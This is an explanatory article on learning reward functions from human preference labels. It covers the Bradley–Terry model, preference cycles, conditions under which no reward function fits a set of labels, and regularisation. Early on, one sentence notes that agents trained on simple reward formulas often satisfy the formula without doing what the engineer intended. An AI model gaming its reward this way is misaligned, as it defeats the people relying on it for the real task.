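# When human preferences contradict each other and no single reward function can satisfy them

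## How is a reward function learned from people's choices?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People compare two pieces of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A neural network learns to score behaviour from many such choices, and the system then trains to earn high scores. The method assumes that one scoring rule can fit the choices. But people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, and some sets of choices conflict so badly that no scoring rule fits them all.

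### Agents, rewards and segments

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that controls a simulated robot, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as the positions of the robot's joints or the picture on a game screen, and takes an action. A reward function gives each step a number, with higher numbers meaning better. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

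In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no ready-made score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer could write a simple formula, based on the robot's sensor readings, that roughly captures the goal, but an agent trained on it will often satisfy the formula without doing what the engineer wanted. People could instead demonstrate the task, but they cannot demonstrate movements for a body very unlike their own. They could also score the agent's behaviour directly as it learns, but the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch.

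But people can recognise good behaviour. Researchers had been learning rewards from human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems with hand-chosen features. That year, Christiano and colleagues made the idea work with deep neural networks and far more complex behaviour.

Their unit of judgement is the trajectory segment, a short stretch of the agent's observations and actions:

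$$\sigma = (o_1, a_1,\; o_2, a_2,\; \ldots,\; o_k, a_k)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $k$ is the number of steps. If $r$ is a reward function, the reward of the whole segment is the plain sum over its steps:

$$R(\sigma) = r(o_1,a_1) + r(o_2,a_2) + \cdots + r(o_k,a_k)$$

A three-step segment with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 has a total reward of 3. The sum gives early and late steps equal weight, so by using it we assume that the person does not care when good things happen in the clip.

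A sum of per-step rewards can express a preference for steady performance. For a task called Reacher, in which a robot arm should keep its tip close to a target, the instructions to annotators said that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. A reward that drops more and more steeply with distance has that effect because, compared with the middling distance, the far steps lose more reward than the near steps gain.

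### The 2017 procedure

The method keeps two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the reward model, which is the trained estimate of the reward function. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as short video clips.
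3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far, and its new estimates go back to the first process.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, which was 15 to 60 steps in the robotics tasks and 25 steps in the Atari games. The annotators, mostly contractors, read a sentence or two about the task, watched two clips and chose the one "in which better things happen". They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not tell. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

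The database stores each answer as a preference label with three parts: the first segment, the second segment, and a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. If the annotator chooses the first segment, all the weight goes on $\mu(1)$. A tie splits the weight evenly, and a "can't tell" is not stored. The label doesn't include the annotator's name or reasons.

Because human time is scarce, the program selects which pairs to show the annotator. It trains several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the labels. It then draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends the annotator those on which the models' predictions of the winner differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The reward estimate is an average over the models, each trained with a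 penalty on large weights so that it does not fit the labels too closely.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A label records which clip won but not by how much, while a reward function deals only in numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It treats a person's choice as a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the rewards:

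$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference between the two totals, so only the difference matters. Suppose one clip has a total reward of 3 and another has 2. The difference is 1, and the model predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

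Training runs this formula backwards. The choices are known and the rewards are not, so the procedure looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

For the two clips with totals of 3 and 2, the label adds $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the loss if the annotator chose the first clip, and $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, if the annotator chose the second. If the totals had differed by 3, choosing the clip with the lower total would have added 3.05. Training on a label raises the reward of the chosen clip and lowers the reward of the other, and the change is larger the less likely the model had predicted that choice to be.

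Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which lowers the predicted 73% to 71% and keeps any prediction from going above 95%.

These experiments were tiny by the standards of 2026. The reward model for the robotics tasks had only two layers of 64 units each. Even so, with 700 human labels per task, the agents came close to matching agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 labels each. Human labels did about as well as labels generated from the true score, or slightly worse, which the paper attributes partly to error and to inconsistency between contractors. Most strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright,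 a behaviour for which no reward function existed. This took 900 choices and less than an hour of human time.

People had to keep providing labels while the agent learned. When they did so only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game of Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

### Preferences "generated by" a reward function

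To test the method against a known answer, Christiano and colleagues needed to say what it means for preferences to come from a reward function. They call preferences "generated by" a reward function $r$ if

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad\text{whenever}\quad R(\sigma^1) > R(\sigma^2)$$

The person prefers whichever segment has the higher total reward. If such an $r$ exists and is known, a researcher can judge the agent by how much reward it collects according to $r$. Some of the experiments guaranteed this by replacing the annotator with a program that always chose the segment with the higher true reward, but human annotators' choices carry no such guarantee.

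A reward function that gives every step the same number meets the definition for any preferences, because two segments of equal length then always have equal totals and the condition never applies. Such a function is useless for training, which needs the converse condition that whenever a person prefers one segment to another, the preferred one has the higher total. The two conditions are equivalent if the person always has a strict preference and no two totals are equal. The rest of the subject concerns preferences for which no reward function can meet the converse condition.

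### From clips to language models

In a language model the response takes the place of the segment. The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for the response as a whole, so there is usually no sum over steps. For two responses to the same prompt the Bradley–Terry formula is otherwise unchanged:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

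*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the standard sequence. The developer first trains the language model to imitate good example responses, then trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and finally uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The survey also states the underlying assumption that some reward function exists for which the difference between any two responses' rewards gives the probability that a person chooses one over the other.

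Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on people's choices but still relies on an implicit reward. Raheja and Pochhi show that a response's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. DPO uses this reward in the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it also gives each response a single number, and contradictory choices are as much a problem for it as for a separate reward model.

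The labels have also stayed simple. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes interfaces that ask annotators how much better one response is, on scales of five or eight points. Almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so slight and strong preferences get the same label.

### What developers use now

People's choices are no longer the main source of reward for the strongest language models. A program can instead check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) date the shift to 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek made large-scale training on automatically checked rewards central to its R1 model. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a recorded conversation about the survey, Lambert judges that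 reward models are still around but are no longer the key target of reinforcement learning. He thinks some human preference data is probably still in use, with synthetic data playing a much bigger part.

Recent technical reports support this and show where developers still use preferences. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that sends each sample to either an automatic checker or a reward model, depending on the task. For conversation, NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final model then learned from several specialists, including the alignment teacher, which handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) mentions paid workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", so Anthropic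 still pays for such choices, though this is little evidence of how much they affect training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. On tasks that are hard to check, the language model itself judges responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The developers report that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

Judges of this kind, known as generative reward models, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and some of them still learn from human choices. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained one partly on a subset of a public collection of about 140,000 human preferences. Such a judge can compare two responses without first giving each a fixed score, but reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward for each response. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair of responses sampled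 for a prompt, and the training procedure then aggregates the results into rewards.

So learned preferences are now used for a smaller set of tasks, the ones where people are most likely to disagree. Two people who check the same sum should agree, but Lambert's examples of what preferences are for include which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder, and those questions have no right answer that could settle a disagreement.

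### Two annotators and one pair of clips

Suppose two annotators compare the same two clips of Hopper. The robot moves slightly further to the right in clip A, but holds its body higher in clip B. Under the 2017 instructions, annotators considered height only if the two robots were "roughly tied" on movement to the right. Both annotators can follow these instructions and still disagree, because the first thinks the difference in distance counts and chooses A, while the second thinks it is too small to matter and chooses B.

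The database now holds one label for A over B and one for B over A, and it doesn't record that they came from different people. A reward function must give each clip one total reward. The first label requires $R(A) > R(B)$ and the second requires $R(B) > R(A)$. No reward function can satisfy both, even with a larger network or a longer training run.

This conflict is easy to spot because both labels concern the same pair. A dataset of thousands of labels, nearly all about different pairs, can contain a contradiction even when no two labels directly oppose each other. Finding it requires an exact test of which sets of labels a reward function can satisfy.

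## When can no reward function satisfy a set of preferences?

The answer depends on how closely the reward function has to fit the preferences. Researchers use at least three standards:

- Every label: in each preference label, the winner has a higher reward than the loser. If some reward function achieves this, the labels are jointly satisfiable.
- Every majority: whenever more than half of the annotators prefer one item to another, that item has the higher reward.
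- Exact percentages: if 70% of annotators prefer one item to another, the Bradley–Terry formula also gives 70%, and it matches the percentage for every other pair too.

Majorities and percentages both describe the pooled preference, which is the share of all annotators who prefer one item to another, whoever they are.

These standards give different answers for the two annotators who disagreed about the Hopper clips. No reward function fits both of their labels. But no reward function can go against the majority, because there isn't one, and the pooled preference is 50%, which a reward function that gives both clips the same reward matches exactly.

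If every annotator prefers A to B, any reward function with $R(A) > R(B)$ fits all the labels, but no finite difference in reward makes the formula give a 100% probability that A is preferred. Training on such labels pushes the two rewards further apart unless something limits their size. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) states the condition that keeps the estimated rewards finite: however the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other group at least once.

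A reward function that fits every label also agrees with every majority among those labels, because fitting them all is possible only if annotators never disagreed about a pair. A reward function that reproduces the exact percentages also agrees with every majority, because the formula gives more than 50% only to the item with the higher reward. Agreeing with majorities is therefore the weakest of the three requirements. It is also hard to check in practice, because a typical dataset has only one label for most pairs, which isn't enough to tell what most annotators would say.

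### Cycles

Suppose a dataset contains the labels A over B, B over C and C over A. These labels form a preference cycle, and a reward function that fits all of them must have

$$R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A)$$

This requires $R(A)$ to be greater than itself, which is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, including the shortest, a pair of opposite labels like those on the Hopper clips.

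If the reward function can give each item any number, it can satisfy every preference unless the preferences contain a cycle. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) represents the data as a graph, with a point for each item and an arrow for each label. If the graph has no cycle, at least one item has never lost. Otherwise we could start at any item, move to one that beat it, and keep going. With a finite number of items, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would make a cycle. So we can give the highest reward to an item that has never lost, set it aside, and repeat with the rest, using a lower reward each time. Every winner then has a higher reward than the item it beat.

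Reward models for language models are close to this case. They score each response as a whole, as *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also does, so the rewards of two different responses need not be related. If the reward model can tell all the responses apart and is flexible enough, it can fit the labels whenever they contain no cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove a matching result for majorities. They say that a reward model $r$ captures a set of pooled preferences if, for any two responses $y$ and $y'$,

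$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{implies}\quad r(y) > r(y')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. A cycle in these majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that no pair splits people exactly evenly, which is automatic if an odd number of people judge every pair. Under that assumption, some reward model captures the preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The theorem doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, or on any other formula that links rewards to percentages, so switching to a different formula can't get around it.

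In one example of a Condorcet cycle, two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Three equally large groups can produce these majorities even if each person's ranking is consistent.

Liu and colleagues also show that if there is any Condorcet cycle, there is one with only three responses. If the shortest cycle had more than three, it would start with some A beating B and end with some Z beating A. If Z also beat B, leaving out A would give a shorter cycle, which is impossible. So B must beat Z, but then A, B and Z form a cycle of three, which is also shorter.

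This shortcut works only if every pair has a winner. In a real dataset, people have compared only a small fraction of the pairs, so a cycle of fifty responses may have no cycle of three among them, and checking every group of three would miss it. Exact ties cause the same problem for the shortcut, but they don't affect the theorem, because an even split doesn't constrain the rewards.

### Exact percentages

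Matching the percentages is much harder than matching the majorities. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = R(A) - R(B)$$

The left side is the log-odds of A over B. If 60% of people prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. At 50% the log-odds are zero, and below 50% they are negative.

Now write $L(A,B)$ for the log-odds of A over B and add them up around a loop of three items:

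$$L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = [R(A)-R(B)] + [R(B)-R(C)] + [R(C)-R(A)] = 0$$

Every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero whatever the rewards are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) calls this total the cycle sum. If the percentages give a nonzero cycle sum, no reward function can reproduce them.

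If every pair has a percentage strictly between 0 and 100 and the cycle sum is zero for every three items, some reward function reproduces the percentages. One such function gives any chosen item A a reward of 0 and every other item X the reward $L(X,A)$. For any two other items X and Y, the zero cycle sum for X, Y and A then gives $L(X,Y) = R(X) - R(Y)$, as the formula requires.

The condition is much older than language models. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and give an equivalent version without logarithms:

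$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(A \succ C)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

If three people each judge one of the pairs, their answers must be equally likely to form a cycle in either direction. Hamilton and colleagues mention that some statisticians call this an "arbitrage free" condition, after a similar rule in currency trading. If a trader could change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and end up with more dollars, the exchange rates couldn't come from a fixed value for each currency.

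In the cycle where each response beats the next with two thirds of the votes, the odds are 2 to 1 each time, so each log-odds is $\log 2$ and the sum around the cycle is $3 \log 2$, or about 2.08. Dong and colleagues use this example to show that some percentages can't come from any single reward, however good the reward model is.

But percentages can fail without any cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities give a clear ranking of A, then B, then C, and any rewards in that order agree with all of them. The cycle sum, though, is

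$$\log 1.5 + \log 1.5 - \log 1.5 = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out that under the Bradley–Terry model, the percentages for two of the pairs determine the third. Here the odds of A over C would have to be $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, so 69% of people would have to prefer A to C. The real figure is 60%, so the model can't fit all three percentages.

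These preferences even pass a fairly demanding test of consistency, which *To stay discovered* (2018) calls strong stochastic transitivity. If at least half of people prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C must be at least as large as the larger of those two shares. Here all three shares are 60 percent, so the preferences just meet this requirement.

A failure of this kind is normal. Ten responses form 45 pairs, which give 45 percentages, but only nine differences in reward can vary freely. An exact match would be a coincidence, and measured percentages also contain random error. So how far off a reward function has to be matters more than whether it can match the percentages exactly. *The Bradley-Terry condition is L1-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) takes this approach, with a fast randomised test that separates tables of percentages a Bradley–Terry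 model fits exactly from tables it can't even approximate.

The examples so far compare as follows:

| Preferences | Fits every label? | Agrees with every majority? | Matches the percentages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People split 50/50 on one pair | No | Yes, as there is no majority | Yes, with equal rewards |
| Everyone prefers A to B | Yes | Yes | No, only in the limit |
| 60% on all three pairs of a ranking | No | Yes | No |
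| Two thirds on each pair of a cycle | No | No | No |

### Conflicts without a cycle

So far we could set each item's reward independently. We can't do this for trajectory segments, because a segment's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. If two segments share a step, changing that step's reward changes both totals. Preferences between segments can therefore conflict in ways that preferences between items with independent rewards can't.

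Let each letter from a to f stand for one step, which is a particular observation together with a particular action. Three labels compare six segments of two steps each:

1. (a, b) over (c, d)
2. (c, e) over (a, f)
3. (d, f) over (b, e)

Writing $a$ for the reward of step a, and so on, the labels require

$$a + b > c + d$$
$$c + e > a + f$$
$$d + f > b + e$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $a+b+c+d+e+f > a+b+c+d+e+f$. No number is greater than itself, so no reward function can fit all three labels.

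Any two of the three labels are compatible. Setting $b$ and $e$ to 1 and all other rewards to 0 fits labels 1 and 2. Setting $a$ and $f$ to 1 instead fits labels 1 and 3, and setting $c$ and $d$ to 1 fits labels 2 and 3.

This dataset has no cycles. Each of the six different segments appears in only one label, so no chain of preferences leads from a segment back to itself. A program that checked only for cycles, or for pairs of labels that contradict each other, would find nothing wrong.

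The method of Bewley and colleagues learns rewards in two stages. It first estimates a total reward for each whole trajectory, ignoring the individual steps, and then uses those totals to work out rewards for the steps. The first stage could fit these three labels by giving the three winners higher totals than the three losers, but the second stage would fail because no step rewards could agree with those totals.

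A sensible person can easily have preferences like this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent should take each action exactly once. We can picture it as a maze with two junctions, where the second junction looks the same whichever way the agent turned at the first. Suppose a person wants the agent to make one left turn and one right turn, in either order. They prefer left-then-right to left-then-left. The first turn is the same in both, so a right turn at the second junction must have a higher reward than a left turn there. They also prefer right-then-left to right-then-right, which requires the left turn at the second junction to have the higher reward. The person's preferences are consistent, but they depend on the combination of turns, which a sum of separate rewards can't express.

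The sum gives every step equal weight. Reinforcement learning often uses discounting, which gives later steps less weight, and this resolves some of the contradictions but not all. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of their formula for human choices, though they thought including it would also have been reasonable. It happens to work in the example with six letters. Step b comes second in (a, b) but first in (b, e), so if second steps count for 10% less, the rewards of b and d no longer cancel and all three labels can be satisfied, though only narrowly. Discounting doesn't help in the maze, where each turn always comes at the same point in the segment. Abel and colleagues prove that no choice of discount makes their example work.

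### A test for any set of labels

A general test covers both cycles and conflicts between sums. It applies whenever the reward is linear in some features, meaning that the reward of a step is a weighted sum of numbers that describe the step. In a driving task, for example, the features might be the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane.

Adding up each feature over the steps of a segment $\sigma$ gives a feature vector $\Phi(\sigma)$ for the whole segment, and its reward is

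$$R(\sigma) = w \cdot \Phi(\sigma)$$

where $w$ is the list of weights that the reward model has to learn. For each label $i$, subtract the loser's feature vector from the winner's:

$$z_i = \Phi(\text{winner}_i) - \Phi(\text{loser}_i)$$

The winner has the higher reward exactly when $w \cdot z_i > 0$. So the labels are jointly satisfiable if a single $w$ makes this true for all of them at once. Gordan's theorem, which the mathematician Paul Gordan proved in 1873, says that exactly one of the following holds:

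- There is a $w$ with $w \cdot z_i > 0$ for every label.
- There are numbers $\lambda_i \geq 0$, not all zero, with $\lambda_1 z_1 + \lambda_2 z_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n z_n = 0$.

In other words, the labels are unsatisfiable exactly when some non-negative weighting makes their difference vectors cancel out.

The two can't both be true. If the vectors cancel, the dot product of $w$ with their weighted sum is zero. But that dot product is also the sum of the terms $\lambda_i (w \cdot z_i)$, which is positive because no term is negative and at least one is positive.

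To see why one of them must be true, suppose no weighting makes the vectors $z_i$ cancel. Then zero is not one of their weighted averages. Let $w$ be the weighted average closest to zero. The line segment from $w$ to any $z_i$ contains only weighted averages, so no point on it is closer to zero than $w$. Therefore $w \cdot z_i \geq w \cdot w > 0$ for every $i$, so $w$ fits every label.

For the example with six letters, use one feature per step, which counts how often that step occurs. With the features in the order a to f, the difference vectors are

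$$z_1 = (1, 1, -1, -1, 0, 0)$$
$$z_2 = (-1, 0, 1, 0, 1, -1)$$
$$z_3 = (0, -1, 0, 1, -1, 1)$$

The three feature differences sum to zero, so $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 1$ shows that the labels are unsatisfiable. The labels in a cycle are unsatisfiable for the same reason. Each item wins once and loses once, so the differences sum to zero whatever the features are.

Counting steps in this way also covers neural networks, even though a network isn't linear in its inputs. A network can at most give each distinct step its own reward, and one feature per step already allows for that. So if the labels fail the test with these features, no reward model that adds up step rewards can fit them, whatever its size. Because the features are whole numbers, the $\lambda_i$ can be whole numbers too. Every contradiction is then a list of labels, perhaps with some repeated, in which the winners together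 contain each step exactly as many times as the losers together do.

Mathematicians found essentially the same condition while studying probability. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023) discusses when a person's judgements that one event is at least as likely as another could come from actual probabilities. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, just as the reward of a segment is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Kraft and colleagues in 1959 and Dana Scott in 1964 answered the question with conditions now called cancellation conditions. Suppose two lists have the same number of events, and every outcome belongs to equally many events on each list. If a person judges each event on the first list to be at least as likely as the matching event on the second, their judgements can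 come from probabilities only if they judge none of those events to be strictly more likely than its match.

There is one such condition for every length of list, so there are infinitely many. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had earlier proposed the single rule that removing the outcomes two events share shouldn't change which of them is more likely. Kraft and colleagues showed that this rule isn't enough. Ibeling and colleagues proved that no finite set of ordinary axioms is enough either without a more powerful rule of inference.

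Checking small groups of preference labels is similarly not enough to rule out a contradiction. Three hundred labels may contradict each other even though any 299 of them can be satisfied together. If the reward has $d$ features, every unsatisfiable dataset contains a contradiction with at most $d + 1$ labels, but this limit is not very restrictive for a reward model with thousands of features.

The test also applies to language models. Dong and colleagues describe a common design in which a pretrained network turns each prompt and response into a list of features, and a small final layer computes a reward from them. If the features are fixed and the final layer is linear, Gordan's theorem applies directly, and labels about completely different prompts can contradict each other.

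Suppose the only feature is response length. On one prompt the annotator prefers a response that is 50 words longer than the other, and on another prompt they prefer one that is 30 words shorter. The differences are 50 and −30, and weights of 3 and 5 make them cancel. The annotator may want a full explanation of one thing and a quick answer about another, but the reward model can't represent that. If two responses have the same features, their difference is zero, so even a single label preferring one of them is unsatisfiable. Whether a set of labels is contradictory can therefore depend on the representation, the features the reward model uses to score a response. Richer features can remove conflicts like these but not cycles.

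Abel and colleagues show that a linear program, a standard and efficient kind of optimisation problem, can check the condition without searching through every combination of labels. The program either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. It maximises the margin, which is the amount by which the winner's reward exceeds the loser's. If even the best reward function can't give every label a positive margin, the labels are unsatisfiable.

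### Rewards that depend on more than one step

The conflicts in the maze and in the example with six letters come from the assumption that the reward of a step depends only on that step. Researchers call such a reward function Markov. Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four.

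"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also tries to measure how common it is for a task to be impossible to express with a Markov reward. The experiments used small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly all the settings tested, some of the tasks were impossible to express, and their share rose as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. So the problem isn't confined to carefully constructed examples. But real tasks aren't random, so the results don't show how often real people's preferences have this structure.

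Abel and colleagues gave counterexamples but did not say exactly which tasks no reward function can express. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), three later papers have given necessary and sufficient conditions for particular types of task and reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* examines classes of task that seem especially important in practice, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the amount of risk the agent takes matters.

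One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole segment. In the example with six letters, we could then give each of the three winners a reward of 1 and each of the three losers a reward of 0. If every segment can have its own reward, only cycles can make the labels unsatisfiable. The same is true of whole responses from a language model.

A short memory is often enough to resolve the conflict. If the reward function in the maze also takes the agent's turn at the first junction as an input, then "right after left" and "right after right" are different steps and can have different rewards. Christiano and colleagues similarly based the reward on the last four observations in their Atari experiments. They also suggested that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, could learn rewards that depend on everything the agent has seen. Such a network could resolve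 a conflict that depends on something ten steps earlier, which is too far back for a reward based on four observations.

Abel and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about this. First, the number of possible histories grows extremely fast. With only two actions, there are more than 33 million sequences of 25 actions, the length of one of the Atari clips. Second, they ask whether the description of the environment would have to change along with the reward. If the reward at the second junction depends on the first turn, an agent that can't remember its first turn can't know what to do.

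Letting every segment have any reward also makes it harder to learn from people. When rewards are sums over steps, a label that ranks (a, b) above (c, d) also affects the predicted reward of every other segment that contains one of those steps. This is partly why a few hundred labels can be enough to train an agent. If every segment can have any reward, the same label has no bearing on segments that nobody has compared, and the agent spends nearly all its time producing new ones. A reward function this unrestricted can fit any labels that don't contain a cycle, but it can't generalise from them unless something else restricts it.

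## What does regularisation mean here, and why does it decide whether preferences conflict?

A dataset of 1,000 preference labels in which no clip appears twice covers 2,000 different clips. A reward function that can give each clip any total reward could fit all 1,000 labels by giving every winner a 1 and every loser a 0. If the annotators had chosen at random, a different set of 1s and 0s would fit their labels equally well. Because each clip appears in only one comparison, the labels can't form a cycle, so they don't conflict however much the annotators disagree.

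Real datasets look a lot like this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that language model developers often have only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in only one comparison. The paper contrasts this with a public leaderboard where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. The leaderboard has far more than that, and a typical preference dataset has far fewer.

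The disagreement remains, though, as a small change to the Hopper example shows. One annotator compares clips A and B and prefers A, where the robot moves slightly further. Another compares clips A′ and B′, which look almost the same as A and B, and prefers B′, where the robot holds its body higher. A lookup table can satisfy both labels by giving high totals to A and B′ and low totals to B and A′. But if clips that look almost the same must get almost the same reward, the two labels conflict nearly as badly as opposite labels on a single pair.

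### Why similar clips need similar rewards

The lookup table is useless for training because it has no entries for the new clips the agent keeps producing. Sun and colleagues compare the problem to rating a new sports team before it has played, when an analyst has to use facts about the team, such as its players and funding. A reward model uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from the prompt and the response. The model can score a new response only if responses with similar embeddings deserve similar rewards.

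For neural networks, Sun and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the true preference probabilities change smoothly with the embedding, the error of the model's predictions shrinks as the number of labels $n$ grows. Apart from constants and logarithms, their upper bound on the error is proportional to

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the preferences are, $\alpha$ comes from a second regularity condition, and $d$ is the number of features. If $(1+\alpha)\beta = 2$ and there are two features, four times as many labels halve the bound. With 98 features, they lower it by less than 3%. So a reward model with many features needs either very smooth preferences or an enormous number of labels.

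Regularisation builds this kind of smoothness or simplicity into the reward model. Developers have several ways to do it:

- A weight penalty adds the sum of the network's squared weights, times a coefficient, to the training loss.
- Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that predictions can't rely on a few units.
- An ensemble averages several reward models that have seen different samples of the labels, which dilutes whatever each one has memorised.
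- Early stopping ends training before the model fits its labels too closely. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, note that a reward model's loss on new labels can get worse after a single pass through the data.
- A bound on reward size keeps every reward within a fixed range, or penalises large ones.
- A narrow representation gives the model few features, so that many different items share the same reward. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, use a strong penalty of this type specifically for annotators who disagree.

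Some penalties act within a single segment. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) penalises the average squared change in reward from one step to the next, and *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) applies a similar idea to neighbouring points in a language model's response. These penalties discourage sudden jumps in reward within a segment but don't directly compare one segment with another.

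Some penalties on rewards don't limit how far apart the rewards can be. *BaseReward* (2025) tests a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each label, which keeps them centred on zero. Rewards of 100 and −100 sum to zero, so the penalty doesn't limit the margin between them and can't make labels conflict. The developers ended up using no regularisation loss in their default training.

### The 2017 settings

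Christiano and colleagues held back $1/e$ of the labels (about 37%) from each reward model in the ensemble. They adjusted the weight penalty to keep the loss on those labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the labels used for training. A much higher ratio would suggest that the model had memorised its training labels, and a ratio close to 1 would suggest that the penalty was too strong for it to learn much detail from them. For the Atari games they also used dropout at a rate of 0.5.

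Disagreement between annotators can lead to a stronger penalty under this rule, even though the rule doesn't measure disagreement directly. Suppose annotators often give opposite answers about near-duplicate clips. A model that memorises both answers has a low training loss but does no better than chance on the next clip of the same kind, so the ratio rises. The rule then requires a stronger penalty, which makes the model less able to fit both annotators' answers.

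The assumption that 10% of answers are random limits the loss from any one label to $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, but puts no limit on the reward function. If a reward model goes against a few labels, its loss on them therefore stays bounded even as its margins on the other labels grow.

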